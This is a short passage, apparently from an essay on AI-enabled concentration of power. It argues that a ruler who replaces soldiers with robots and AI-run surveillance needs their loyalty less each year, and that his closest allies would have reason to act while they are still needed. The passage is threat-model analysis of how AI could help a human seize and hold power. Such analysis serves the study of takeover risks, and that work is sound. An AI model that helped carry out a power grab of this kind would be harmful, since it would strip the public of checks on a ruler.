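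The ruler might not reward soldiers who stay loyal through the dangerous stage, because he would need them less each year. By the last stage in the table, he could keep them loyal for a small part of his income or dismiss them with little risk. His closest allies would probably keep their positions longest, because they control the robots, the keys or the surveillance. If Forethought is right that AI could eventually do this work too, these allies would have the same reason as the soldiers to act while he still needed them.
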